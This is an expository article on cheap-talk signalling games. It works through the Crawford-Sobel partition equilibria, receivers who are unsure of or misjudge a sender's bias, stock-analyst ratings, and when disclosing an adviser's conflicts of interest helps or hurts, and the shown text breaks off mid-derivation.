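# Cheap talk when the receiver does not know, or misjudges, the sender's bias

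## What does a biased sender tell a receiver who knows the bias?

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that is free to send, binds nobody and gives the listener no way to check it. For example, a broker tells an investor that a share is worth buying, or a department tells the finance ministry how much a bridge should cost. The sender knows something that the receiver does not, and the receiver has to act on what she hears. The interesting cases arise when the two want nearly the same thing. The broker, for instance, would like the investor to do well, but would also like the commission.

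Most economic work on the subject builds on the model in Crawford and Sobel (1982), *Strategic Information Transmission*. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, notes that Green and Stokey independently developed a similar game in an article that circulated in 1981. In the 1982 model, the receiver knows exactly how far the sender's preferences differ from her own. This is a strong assumption, and later work has relaxed it in several ways, but nearly all of that work compares its results with the original case.

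### The game

The state is a number x drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees x, but the receiver knows only how it was drawn. The sender then sends any message he likes, and the receiver reads it and chooses an action a, which is also a number.

The receiver wants her action a to match the state x, and her loss is (a − x)². The sender wants the action to be x + b, where b is his bias, and his loss is (a − x − b)². Here b is positive, so he always wants a somewhat higher action than is best for her. In Sobel's example of spending on a public project, both sides want the outlay to be close to what the project needs, but the sender prefers to spend a little more. The talk is cheap because the message itself appears in neither loss. Both players know b, both loss functions and the probability distribution of x, and the sender cannot commit beforehand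 to any way of reporting.

An equilibrium of this game is a reporting rule for the sender and a reading rule for the receiver, each a best response to the other. In each state x, the sender sends a message that leads to the action nearest to x + b. The receiver uses Bayes' rule and the sender's actual reporting rule to work out how likely each state is given the message, then chooses the average state, which minimizes her expected squared error. A receiver who reasons this way is sophisticated. She interprets a message by when this sender would use it rather than by its literal meaning.

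One equilibrium, called babbling, always exists. The sender says the same thing in every state, and the receiver ignores him and picks 1/2. Because she ignores him, he has no reason to say anything more informative. Her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833, which is the variance of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Sobel points out that babbling is an equilibrium even at b = 0, so two people with identical interests can still fail to communicate.

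The opposite extreme is full revelation, where the receiver learns x exactly. Any positive bias rules it out. Suppose b = 0.04 and the receiver could read the exact state off every message. A sender who sees 0.50 would then send the message he sends at 0.54 and get the action he wants. If she responded by subtracting 0.04 from every claim, he would add 0.08, and whatever discount she chose, he would add 0.04 more than that.

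### Where the intervals come from

The remaining equilibria lie in between, and in them the receiver can take only finitely many different actions. The argument here adapts steps from Sobel's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2007). Suppose a low action and a high action both occur in equilibrium. In some state x the sender is indifferent between them, so his preferred action, x + b, lies exactly halfway. In every higher state he prefers the high action, so the receiver takes the low one only in response to states at or below x. The low action is an average of those states, so it cannot exceed x. It is therefore at least b below the halfway point, and the high action is equally far above it, so any two actions are at least 2b apart. With b = 0.04, that leaves room for at most thirteen actions, and the true limit is four.

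The sender always chooses the action nearest to x + b, which rises with x, so the states that lead to any one action form an interval. In effect, the sender tells the receiver only which interval the state lies in. This is called a partition equilibrium.

The lengths of the intervals follow from the sender at a boundary. Let his state be t, with an interval of length ℓ below it and one of length ℓ′ above. If he reports the lower interval, the receiver picks its midpoint, t − ℓ/2. If he reports the upper one, she picks t + ℓ′/2. He wants t + b, and he has to be indifferent, because otherwise the boundary would lie somewhere else. So the two actions must be equally far from t + b:

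ℓ/2 + b = ℓ′/2 − b, which gives ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. The sender is always tempted to exaggerate, and at a boundary he stays honest only because the higher claim would raise the receiver's action further than he wants. High claims therefore have to be vague enough to deter him, or the receiver could not believe the low ones.

Since N intervals must together fill the stretch from 0 to 1, and the extra lengths add up to 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = 2bN(N − 1), the shortest interval has length

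ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N.

The first interval has positive length only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. An equilibrium with two intervals therefore requires a bias below 1/4, one with three a bias below 1/12, and one with four a bias below 1/24. When b is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling. This is because, with a bias above 1/4, a sender who sees x = 0 finds the action 1/2 that he gets from babbling closer to what he wants than the action 0 that he would get if the receiver knew the truth.

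Crawford and Sobel proved the general version for a wide class of preferences, in which both sides want a higher action in a higher state and the sender always wants a higher action than the receiver does. The number of intervals has a maximum, and an equilibrium exists for every number from one up to that maximum. The theorem has stood, but the published proof had mistakes, and no correction was published until *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) gave a counterexample to some of the proof's statements and supplied a correct version. The arithmetic above depends on the uniform odds and the squared losses, but not on the faulty steps. For games with arbitrary finite lists of states and actions, *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) showed that even approximating the sender's best equilibrium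 beyond a certain accuracy is NP-hard, so nobody has an efficient general method for it and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Cheap talk also requires some shared interest between sender and receiver. A job applicant who wants the highest possible wage whatever his ability will say whatever brings that wage, so his claims about ability carry no information. Cheap talk can be informative because a sender who sees a low state wants a lower action than one who sees a high state.

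### Two biases worked through

If b = 0.04, four intervals are possible because 2 × 0.04 × 4 × 3 = 0.96 is less than 1, but five are not because 2 × 0.04 × 5 × 4 = 1.6. The shortest interval has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and each later one is 0.16 longer than the one before, so the lengths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The boundaries fall at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the receiver's four actions are the midpoints 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 and 0.755. A sender at the boundary 0.18 wants 0.22, which is 0.125 from both neighbouring actions, so the sender is indifferent between them, as equilibrium requires.

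When the state falls in an interval of length ℓ, the receiver's expected squared error is ℓ²/12. This happens with probability ℓ, so her total expected loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over the intervals. For b = 0.04 the loss is 0.0132, compared with 0.0833 for babbling, so talk with a mildly biased adviser removes about 84 per cent of the loss she would have without him. Almost three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the top interval, where she learns only that the state exceeds 0.51.

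With b = 0.12 only two intervals fit, of length 0.26 and 0.74. The receiver picks 0.13 or 0.63, and her loss is 0.0352, so the adviser removes 58 per cent of the babbling loss. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tabulated the exact equilibria for these and two further biases, as a yardstick for language models that they put in the sender's place:

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Interval lengths | Receiver's loss |
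|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 up to 0.263, in steps of 0.04 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | 1 | 0.0833 |

Putting the lengths into the sum gives the loss in closed form:

receiver's loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the receiver's expected loss if the N intervals were equal, and the second is the loss added because they are unequal. At b = 0.04 the terms are 0.0052 and 0.0080, so the unequal lengths that keep the sender honest add more to her loss than having only four categories does.

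The table shows the most informative equilibrium for each bias, but at b = 0.04 there are also equilibria with three, two and one interval, with losses of 0.0135, 0.0224 and 0.0833. The definition of equilibrium does not select the best one, but there are two reasons to use it as the benchmark. First, Crawford and Sobel showed that, under a further regularity condition that the uniform case meets, before the sender learns the state both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Second, Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed a test called "no incentive to separate", which *Signaling Games* describes. Under this test, the sender with the lowest state in a plausible equilibrium should not wish that the receiver knew it. At b = 0.04 that sender wants the action 0.04, and if the receiver knew his state she would choose 0, which is 0.04 away. The three-interval equilibrium gives him 0.087,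 which is 0.047 away, so he would rather she knew. The four-interval equilibrium gives him 0.005, which is 0.035 away, so he would not. Only the four-interval equilibrium passes. The test is reasonable, but it is an addition to the theory, and real pairs of people may well get stuck in a worse equilibrium.

### What the bias costs, and whom

The receiver in this model can be badly wrong, but never in a predictable direction. At b = 0.12, for example, she chooses 0.63 when the state is 0.27. Her action is the average of the states in which the sender sends that message, so her errors average to zero for each message and therefore overall. Across all states her average action is 1/2, the same as the average state, whether the bias is 0.01 or 0.12. The sender would like that average to be 1/2 + b, but his bias has no effect on it and only reduces the information she gets.

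This holds however inflated the language gets. Words in the model have no meaning apart from their use, so a sender may call every state "excellent" or add 0.3 to every figure, and the receiver, who knows when he does it, is not misled. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studied a variant in which lying carries a cost and words do have literal meanings. Senders there almost always claim a higher state than the true one, but the receiver is "not systematically deceived", because she expects the inflation and corrects for it. The sender cannot simply stop inflating, because she would discount the plain truth too and conclude that the state was lower than it is.

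The sender's bias hurts him too. His expected loss equals the receiver's plus b². At b = 0.12 he loses 0.0496, compared with 0.0144 under full revelation. Both would be better off if he could commit in advance to reporting the state exactly. But once he has seen x, he would always rather report a slightly higher value, and because she knows this, his reports are vague.

### Three ways of not knowing the bias

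All of these results depend on what the receiver knows. She can interpret a message as "between 0.26 and 1" only because she knows that b is 0.12 and can work out from it when the sender would send that message. Babichenko and colleagues explicitly require, in their finite version of the game, that the receiver know both the probabilities of the states and the sender's reporting rule. She might lack that knowledge in three quite different ways.

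The receiver may be unsure of the sender's bias but know the odds of each possible bias. Suppose half of all advisers are aligned with her, meaning they have no bias, and half have a bias of 0.12. She knows this split but can't tell which kind of adviser she has met. Sender and receiver still start from the same probabilities, which economists call a common prior. She still responds to each message with a correct average, now taken over kinds of sender as well as states. Her errors therefore still cancel across all the advisers she might face, although she tends to overshoot with the biased ones and undershoot with the aligned ones.

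A receiver may instead not reason about motives at all and take messages literally. A sender with a bias of 0.12 who sees 0.50 tells this credulous receiver "0.62", and she chooses 0.62. As long as he has room to exaggerate, her action is too high by the full amount of the bias. In a single exchange, she behaves just like a receiver who has wrongly concluded that the sender is unbiased and will report honestly. The two behave differently once they learn about the sender's motives, for instance that he earns a commission. The reasoning receiver then interprets the next message differently, while the credulous one still takes it literally.

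Finally, the receiver may reason correctly from a wrong belief about the bias. Suppose she believes that b is 0.04 when it is really 0.12, and the sender knows how she interprets his messages. She uses the four-interval code from the worked example, and he sends the message that leads to whichever of her four actions suits him best. The message she takes to mean "between 0.18 and 0.51" then comes from states between 0.10 and 0.43, so she chooses 0.345 when the average of those states is 0.265. She discounts what she hears, but by too little. A single exchange doesn't reveal her mistake, because every message he sends is one she expected to hear sometimes.

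## Why does any doubt about the sender's motives make full revelation impossible?

An investor who reads a stock analyst's report usually does not know what the analyst stands to gain from it. Some analysts want only to be right. Others work for investment banks, which rely on their analysts to help land deals and may earn trading commissions when clients follow the advice (Wang 2009, *Reputation acquisition of underwriter analysts*). *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts* (Blanes i Vidal 2003) opens with Henry Blodget, a star analyst who publicly rated the shares of excite@home a long-term buy but called them "such a piece of crap" in private e-mails. When the e-mails came out, he had to pay a $4 million fine and lost the right to work in the securities industry.

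Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, built this doubt into the cheap-talk model. Their analyst is either aligned with the investor or biased upwards, and the investor knows only how likely each is. Blanes i Vidal, who used the biased analyst's payoff in his own model, gives it as 2ba − (a − x)², where a is the investor's action and x the state. The first term rewards the analyst for a higher action, and the second penalises him for any gap between the action and the state. The formula equals −(a − x − b)² plus terms that the action does not affect, so this analyst has the same preferences over actions as the sender with bias b in the standard model.

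Morgan and Stocken found that full revelation is impossible if the investor has any doubt about the analyst's incentives. They also found that rating systems with a few categories, like those brokerages commonly use, arise as equilibria without anyone imposing them. An analyst whose incentives are aligned with the investor's can never credibly convey good news, though under certain conditions he can credibly convey bad news.

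### The proof

Let p be the probability that the sender is aligned, and let the state again be uniform between 0 and 1. A biased sender will not reveal the state exactly, since any known bias already rules that out. The new claim is that even an aligned sender, who wants the receiver to know the truth, has no way to tell her in some states.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the receiver always chooses exactly the right action when the sender is aligned. Then for every number m between 0 and 1, some message leads her to choose m, because an aligned sender in state m must be able to get her to choose m.

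The biased sender can send those messages too. In state x he wants the action x + b, and some message produces it as long as x + b is at most 1. So in state m − b he sends the message for m.

The receiver understands this. When she gets the message for m, the state is m if the sender is aligned and m − b if he is biased. Under uniform odds the two states are equally likely beforehand, so her best action is

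p·m + (1 − p)(m − b) = m − (1 − p)b.

If the sender is aligned with probability p and otherwise overstates the state by b, the receiver's best choice after message m is m − (1 − p)b. This is less than m, which contradicts the assumption that she chooses m. With p = 0.9 and b = 0.12, for example, the message 0.50 comes from a state of 0.50 nine times in ten and from 0.38 otherwise, so she should choose 0.488. Her choice is then too low when an aligned sender truthfully reports 0.50.

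An aligned sender who sees 0.50 might try to make up the difference by asking for 0.512. This fails because the proof depends only on the actions that messages lead to, whatever their wording. A biased sender in state 0.38 wants to use any words that produce the action 0.50. A solemn declaration of honesty fails for the same reason. If some phrase persuaded the receiver that the sender was aligned, biased senders would use it too, since the choice of words has no direct effect on their payoff.

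The size of the doubt does not matter to the proof either. At p = 0.999 the correction (1 − p)b is only 0.00012, but that is still a contradiction. Even a tiny doubt has a large effect at the top of the scale. Biased senders in every state from 0.88 upwards want an action of 1 or more, so they would send the message for 1. An aligned sender would send it only when the state is exactly 1, which has probability zero. The receiver would therefore conclude that the message came from a biased sender, however rare such senders are, and choose 0.94.

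With other distributions of the state, the weights on m and m − b change, but the weighted average of the two is still below m whenever both are possible. The result also holds if biased senders have upward biases of different sizes. It does not show how much the receiver loses, which depends a good deal on how likely she is to meet a biased sender and how biased he is.

### A biased sender who always sends the top message

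The loss is easiest to calculate when the biased sender's bias is so large that he always wants the highest action he can get. The example and its figures are original and do not come from Morgan and Stocken.

In this equilibrium, aligned senders report the state exactly if it is below a cutoff c and send a single "top message" for all states above c. Biased senders send the top message in every state.

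The receiver's action after the top message has to equal c. If it were anything else, an aligned sender whose state was just above c would get closer to what he wants by reporting a state just below c. Her action also has to be the average state among everyone who sends the message. Aligned senders with states above c make up a share p(1 − c) of all cases, and their average state is (1 + c)/2. Biased senders make up a share 1 − p, and since they send the message regardless of the state, their average is 1/2. So

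c = [p(1 − c)(1 + c)/2 + (1 − p)/2] / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)],

which simplifies to pc² − 2c + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is

c = 1/(1 + √(1 − p)).

The biased sender must also have no reason to deviate. The highest action available is c, and in state 0 he wants the action b. If b were below c, he could get that action by reporting the state b, so the equilibrium requires a bias of at least c. If the receiver knew the sender had a bias that large, he could tell her nothing, because babbling is the only equilibrium once a known bias reaches 1/4.

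| Chance that the sender is aligned (p) | Cutoff c | How often the receiver gets the top message | Loss if the sender is aligned | Loss if he is biased | Receiver's overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 71% | 0.0237 | 0.0907 | 0.0572 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 32% | 0.0046 | 0.1508 | 0.0192 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 10% | 0.0003 | 0.2507 | 0.0028 |

The receiver's overall loss is (1 − p) / (3(1 + √(1 − p))²). When nobody is aligned (p = 0), this equals 1/12, the loss under babbling, and it shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. The receiver avoids about 97 per cent of the babbling loss at p = 0.99, even though full revelation is impossible, but only 31 per cent at p = 0.5.

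Even a few biased senders affect many more messages than their own. The top message arrives with probability √(1 − p), so if one sender in a hundred is biased, one message in ten is the top one. Nine in ten of these top messages come from aligned senders with something very good to report. The receiver can't tell them from the ones biased senders send, so an aligned sender who sees a perfect 1.00 gets the action 0.91.

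Most of the receiver's loss still comes from biased senders. At p = 0.9 they are a tenth of all senders but account for 78 per cent of the loss. When she meets one, her expected loss is 0.151, nearly twice what she would lose by ignoring him. That loss rises with her trust in senders generally, to 0.251 at p = 0.99. A biased sender benefits when most senders are aligned, because at p = 0.99 the receiver chooses 0.91 after hearing his message, but would have chosen 0.50 if she had known he was biased.

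The receiver's errors still cancel out across senders. At p = 0.9, her action is on average 0.26 too high with biased senders and 0.029 too low with aligned ones, who are nine times as common. An aligned sender is therefore worse off because of what a biased sender would do in his place.

Wang proves a general version of this equilibrium, in which the state can be any number, positive or negative, and the biased analyst wants the investor's belief to be as high as possible. The cutoff equation above for the uniform case is a special case of Wang's. If the state follows a bell curve, the cutoffs for p = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 are about 0.28, 0.90 and 1.72 standard deviations above the mean. Wang also compares the equilibrium to one that Morgan and Stocken found for a state with a lowest and a highest value.

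No other equilibrium of Wang's game leads to a higher action than c. Suppose aligned senders used the top message whenever their state was above some other point u. If u were below the average state of everyone sending the message, leaving out the aligned senders nearest to u would raise that average. If u were above the average, including aligned senders with states just below u would raise it. The average is therefore highest when it equals u, and c is defined as that point. At p = 0.9, a cut at 0.5 gives an action of 0.70, a cut at 0.9 gives 0.71, and the cut at 0.76 gives 0.76. Wang also shows that the investor and both types of analyst prefer this equilibrium to all the others, which is a good reason to treat it as the benchmark, though people won't necessarily find it.

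Wang concludes that an unbiased analyst can reveal more when the value of a firm is more uncertain, because the cutoff is proportional to the standard deviation of the state. The range of values he can report does widen, but if the whole distribution stretches by the same factor as the cutoff, the proportion of states he can report stays the same, and the investor's loss grows with the square of that factor.

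### Why the receiver believes bad news

In this example, only an aligned sender sends a message below the top one, because a biased sender who did so would get a lower action than he wants. The receiver can therefore take "0.30" at face value, and the sender's reputation, meaning her probability that he is aligned, rises to 1. After the top message, it falls from p to 1 − √(1 − p), or from 0.90 to 0.68 when p = 0.9.

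A message is credible when a biased sender would not want the receiver to act on it. If the bias is upward, this can be true only of messages that lead to low actions, which explains Morgan and Stocken's asymmetry between good news and bad news.

"Good news" here means states at the upper end of the scale. The cutoff c is always above 1/2, so an aligned sender can credibly report some above-average states, such as 0.70 in the example when nine senders in ten are aligned (p = 0.9). The top message still conveys some information, since at p = 0.9 it raises the receiver's choice from 0.50 to 0.76. But an aligned sender cannot show her that the state is 0.95 rather than 0.80, because she will choose 0.76 either way.

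How much bad news is credible depends on the size of the bias, and the example lets aligned senders reveal more than they can in Morgan and Stocken's own equilibrium. In that equilibrium, as Blanes i Vidal describes it, the aligned analyst can reveal only states below b, where b is the bias and the lowest possible state is 0. A biased sender in the lowest state already wants the action b, so he has no reason to send a message that leads to a lower action. Every action above b is one that a biased sender wants in some state.

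If a share cannot be worth less than nothing and biased analysts want investors to value it $5 too high, an aligned analyst could credibly give exact values only below $5, which is little help for a share worth $40. Blanes i Vidal therefore objects that the equilibrium applies to a very limited range in most real cases, and to none when the state has no lowest value, because for any m there is then a state m − b in which a biased sender wants the action m. The state in Wang's model has no lowest value either, yet an aligned analyst there can report every value up to the cutoff. The results are consistent because Wang's biased analyst wants the highest belief in every state, which amounts to an unlimited bias, so he never wants an investor to believe a moderate number.

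Aligned advisers can therefore distinguish themselves more easily from an extremely biased adviser than from a slightly biased one. The extremely biased adviser does more harm when the receiver meets him, but his messages all fall in a narrow range, so the receiver can trust messages outside it.

To get an asymmetry that did not depend on a lowest state, Blanes i Vidal changed the aligned type. His honest analyst always reports exactly what he knows instead of choosing messages strategically, perhaps because of a code of ethics or fear of penalties for lying. The biased analyst exaggerates, and he has to exaggerate more when his information is more favourable, because the investor is more suspicious of high forecasts. This in turn gives her more reason to be suspicious. In equilibrium, the investor's response rises with the forecast, but by less and less, and beyond some point it stops rising.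 It also rises more slowly if she was more suspicious to begin with. Blanes i Vidal then looked for the same pattern in share prices.

His model shows that full revelation can fail even if the honest sender always reports truthfully. However, the 2003 draft contains a mistake. Its formula for the investor's response ignores that a biased analyst's messages become more thinly spread as his exaggeration grows, so it gives those messages too much weight. With the missing factor included, the exaggeration that the biased analyst needs still becomes infinite at some finite state, so the impossibility result stands, but the exact shape of the investor's response is less certain.

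### Smaller biases and rating categories

The impossibility proof also shows that aligned senders cannot report exactly on any interval of states above b, however short. Suppose b = 0.12 and aligned senders could report every state between 0.50 and 0.51 exactly. Biased senders with states between 0.38 and 0.39 would want the same actions and send the same messages, so the receiver would choose lower actions than the aligned senders intended. Aligned senders with neighbouring states therefore have to share messages, which group the states into categories.

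When half of all senders are aligned and the other half have a bias of 0.12, one equilibrium has exact messages over a short range at the bottom and three categories above it. These figures are also an original calculation.

| Message | Aligned senders use it for states | Biased senders use it for states | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact state | below 0.098 | never | the state itself |
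| "Low" | 0.098 to 0.193 | 0 to 0.073 | 0.098 |
| "Middle" | 0.193 to 0.503 | 0.073 to 0.383 | 0.288 |
| "High" | 0.503 to 1 | 0.383 to 1 | 0.718 |

An aligned sender is indifferent between "middle" and "high" when the state is 0.503, halfway between the actions they lead to, 0.288 and 0.718. A biased sender wants an action 0.12 higher than the state, so he is indifferent at 0.383. The two types therefore use the same three words for different ranges of states, and each word covers a mixture of better and worse cases. The receiver's loss is 0.019.

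Here, both the aligned and the biased sender use even the message "low". When the receiver hears it, the average state is 0.146 if the sender is aligned and 0.037 if he is biased, and she chooses 0.098. In the earlier example, the biased sender's bias was so large that he never sent the lower messages. A sender with a bias of 0.12 wants moderate actions when the state is poor, and he sends moderate messages to get them. Only the aligned sender makes exact reports below 0.098.

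Away from the two ends of the scale, each category is longer than the one below it by 4(1 − p)b. The same rule holds for a sender with a known bias, except that here the average bias across all senders, (1 − p)b, replaces b. If 99 senders in a hundred are aligned and the other has a bias of 0.12, each category is only 0.0048 longer than the one below it, so many fine categories can fit. Doubt about the sender's motives therefore need not limit communication to a few coarse categories when the average bias is small.

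The theory shows that the few ratings brokerages use, such as "strong buy", "buy" and "hold", can be stable in a market where clients don't trust every analyst. It doesn't show that brokerages adopted them for that reason, since short lists are also easier to read and compare. Coarse ratings are also not necessarily the best that the two sides could do. Suppose nine senders in ten are aligned and a biased sender always sends the top message. One equilibrium has just two ratings, and aligned senders use the better one for states above 0.46. The receiver chooses 0.23 after the worse rating and 0.69 after the better one. Her loss is 0.032, compared with 0.019 in the equilibrium where aligned senders report low states exactly.

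### What the argument takes for granted

The proof assumes that a biased sender is biased upwards. Suppose instead that biased senders were equally likely to want an action 0.12 too high or 0.12 too low. In the middle of the scale, the message for state m would be sent as often in state m − 0.12 as in state m + 0.12, so the receiver's best action would be m. She would understand aligned senders correctly there, but would be off by 0.12 whenever the sender was biased. Full revelation would still fail because, near the ends of the scale, there are no states above 1 or below 0 to balance the average.

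With larger biases in both directions, very bad news is no longer more credible than very good news. Suppose nine senders in ten are aligned, one in twenty always sends the top message and one in twenty always sends the bottom one. The same calculation as before gives two cutoffs, and aligned senders can report exactly only states between 0.19 and 0.81. A patient is in this position if they think a doctor may be either too keen on surgery or too reluctant to operate.

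Letting the receiver check the facts would not necessarily solve the problem. In Mezzetti's *Manipulative Disclosure* (2020), the expert's information is verifiable, but the decision maker does not know the direction of the expert's bias. Some biased experts still get exactly the decision they want, and most of the others move her decision part of the way toward the one they want. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) instead considers doubt about how much the sender knows. In the persuasion games it studies, where senders disclose or withhold information, truth-telling stops being an equilibrium once the receiver has that doubt.

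The receiver also needs p and b to interpret each message. In the examples she knows both, and the sender knows that she does. Being unsure of p adds no difficulty in a single exchange. If she thinks p is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, she should act as if it were 0.9, provided the sender knows she reasons this way. But if she has the wrong p, she will discount the top message by the wrong amount and her errors will no longer cancel.

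Finally, the sender and receiver meet only once. In the example with the top message, a biased sender who reported "0.30" would fully convince the receiver that he was aligned, but her trust is of no use to him because the game ends there. If they were to meet again, he might accept a worse outcome now to gain her trust, and a low message would no longer prove that he was aligned.

Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, found that in many cases both sender and receiver do better when the sender's bias stays hidden, even though disclosure would remove the doubt that causes these problems.

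## Is the receiver better off knowing the sender's bias?

A receiver who learns the sender's bias may end up with less information than before, because the sender will change what he says if he expects her to correct for it. Regulators often respond to doubts about an adviser's motives by making him declare them. In the United States, investment advisers must reveal conflicts of interest and lobbyists must name their clients. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) links such rules to the idea that a listener who knows an expert's bias can correct for it.

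Several economists have found that disclosing the sender's bias can do harm in the cheap-talk game. In Li's *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* (2003), the receiver does not know whether the sender wants a higher or a lower action than she does, and disclosure never helps either of them. Dimitrakas and Sarafidis (2005) studied biases of unknown size and, according to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, found that disclosure can hurt communication there too. Li and Madarasz compared a rule that forces the sender to reveal his bias with a regime in which the receiver can learn about it only through cheap talk.

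### A bias that may point either way

Suppose the sender is equally likely to want an action b higher or b lower than the receiver's ideal. The receiver knows b and the odds, but not the direction. The state is uniform between 0 and 1, as before. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

The simplest informative equilibrium has two messages, "low" and "high". The two directions are equally likely, so the receiver's two actions lie at equal distances on either side of 1/2. A sender with an upward bias says "high" when x + b is above 1/2, which means in states above 1/2 − b. A sender with a downward bias says "high" only in states above 1/2 + b. Averaging over both kinds of sender, the receiver chooses 1/4 + b² after "low" and 3/4 − b² after "high". Her loss is

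1/12 − (1/4 − b²)².

If the receiver does not know the direction of a bias of size b = 0.12, her actions are 0.264 and 0.736 and her loss is 0.028, compared with 0.035 if she knew the direction. At b = 0.3 her loss is 0.058. If she knew the direction of a bias that large, babbling would be the only equilibrium and her loss would be 0.083.

Two messages can be informative for any bias below 1/2 if the receiver does not know its direction, but only for a bias below 1/4 if she does. If she knows that the bias is upward, she lowers both actions by b, to 1/4 − b and 3/4 − b. This makes "high" more attractive to the sender in poor states, so he starts to say it at 1/2 − 2b, rather than at 1/2 − b as he would without her adjustment. Once b reaches 1/4, he says "high" in every state. If she does not know the direction, she has as much reason to suspect understatement as exaggeration, so the midpoint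 between her actions stays at 1/2. An upward-biased sender in state 0 then still prefers "low" as long as b is below 1/2.

The receiver can get more than two messages. In the earlier examples, each category in the middle of the scale was longer than the one below it by four times the average bias. Here the average bias is zero, so the categories need not lengthen, and there is no limit on their number. In the limit, the sender asks for the action he wants, and the receiver takes it if it lies between b and 1 − b, because overstatement and understatement cancel out in that range, as they did in the earlier case of opposite biases.

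The equilibrium also holds at the ends of the range of states. A downward sender in a state below 2b wants an action below b, which he cannot get, so he sends the lowest message. Those states average b, so the receiver chooses b. Her loss in this equilibrium is b² − (4/3)b³.

| Bias, up or down with equal odds | Direction unknown, two messages | Direction unknown, finest messages | Direction known |
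|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0216 | 0.0015 | 0.0132 |
| 0.12 | 0.0278 | 0.0121 | 0.0352 |
| 0.20 | 0.0392 | 0.0293 | 0.0608 |
| 0.30 | 0.0577 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 |
| 0.40 | 0.0752 | 0.0747 | 0.0833 |

At a bias of 0.04, whether the receiver is better off knowing the bias's direction depends on which equilibrium the two sides find. If she doesn't know it and they use only two messages, she does worse than with the four messages that a known bias allows. If they find the finest equilibrium, she does better not knowing the direction at every bias below 1/2. Her loss is then b² − (4/3)b³, which is less than b² and stays below 1/12 until b = 1/2. With a known bias, her loss is always more than b² when there are at least two intervals, and it is 1/12 with babbling.

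The sender gains as well. Over most of the scale he gets exactly the action he wants, and at b = 0.12 his expected loss is 0.005 instead of 0.050. This agrees with the result of Li and Madarasz, which Li and Liu (2022) restate in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*. With uniform odds and squared losses, both sides are strictly better off if the direction of the bias stays hidden, as long as the bias is not too big.

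Li and Madarasz also identify situations in which talk can reveal the sender's bias and still be useful, but a rule requiring him to declare it would end meaningful communication. The same is true in the example with b = 0.3. In the finest equilibrium, only a downward sender sends the lowest message, so the receiver learns the direction of his bias when she hears it. If the sender had to declare that direction first, he could tell her nothing about the state.

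Li found that equilibria have the partition form described by Crawford and Sobel. The limiting equilibrium at exactly even odds fits that form only loosely, because its intervals in the middle of the scale have shrunk to points. With any imbalance in the odds, the categories again lengthen along the scale and their number is finite. If three senders in four have an upward bias of 0.12 and the fourth has a downward bias of the same size, the average bias is 0.06 and each middle category is 0.24 longer than the one below it. With two messages, the receiver's loss is then 0.029, slightly more than the 0.028 at even odds. Li also found that the receiver does better when the odds are more balanced and the bias is smaller.

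### When only the size is unknown

Disclosure may hurt the receiver even when every possible bias points the same way, so that her suspicions cannot cancel out. Suppose the bias is 0.09 or 0.24 with equal probability. If she knows the bias is 0.09, the sender can tell her whether the state is above or below 0.32. If she knows it is 0.24, he can tell her only whether the state is above or below 0.02, which is almost worthless. Her average loss under disclosure is 0.054.

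Without disclosure, both kinds of sender use the same two words, and the receiver chooses 0.106 or 0.588. The sender with the smaller bias says "high" in states above 0.257, and the one with the larger bias in states above 0.107. The receiver's loss falls to 0.049. The less biased sender becomes somewhat less informative, but the more biased one now says something useful, because the receiver discounts his words less than his bias warrants. Li and Madarasz describe this pattern, in which hiding the bias makes communication more precise for the more biased type and may do the same for the less biased type when the two are biased in different directions.

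Disclosure helps, however, in the earlier example where a share p of senders are aligned and the rest always send the top message. Without disclosure, the receiver's loss was (1 − p) / (3(1 + √(1 − p))²). If she knows which kind of sender she faces, an aligned sender can tell her the exact state and a biased one can tell her nothing, so her loss is (1 − p)/12. At p = 0.9, disclosure cuts her loss from 0.0192 to 0.0083. The proportional reduction grows as biased senders become rarer, approaching three quarters as p nears 1.

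Here the biased sender conveys no useful information whether or not the receiver knows his bias. Hiding the bias only lets him send the messages that aligned senders need to convey their information.

Disclosure can also help the receiver when the direction of the bias is uncertain. In the earlier case with 90 per cent aligned senders, 5 per cent who always want the highest action and 5 per cent who always want the lowest, the receiver loses 0.022 if the bias is hidden and 0.008 if it is disclosed. Chakraborty and Harbaugh summarise Li and Madarasz as showing that disclosure "always" hurts when the direction is uncertain, but Li and Madarasz claim this only for "many scenarios". The stronger claim fails when some senders are aligned and others are extreme.

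### What decides between the two

For biases that are small compared with the scale, an approximation shows what matters. A sender with bias β in state x chooses his message by looking at x + β. The receiver's error then has two independent parts. One comes from the width of the categories, which depends on the average bias across senders. The other is the difference between this sender's bias and the average, which she cannot see. If she knows the bias, she avoids the second part, but the width of the categories then depends on the bias of the sender in front of her. A known bias of b costs her about b/3 when b is small. So, roughly:

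loss if the bias is hidden = (size of the average bias)/3 + variance of the bias

loss if she knows the bias = (average size of the bias)/3

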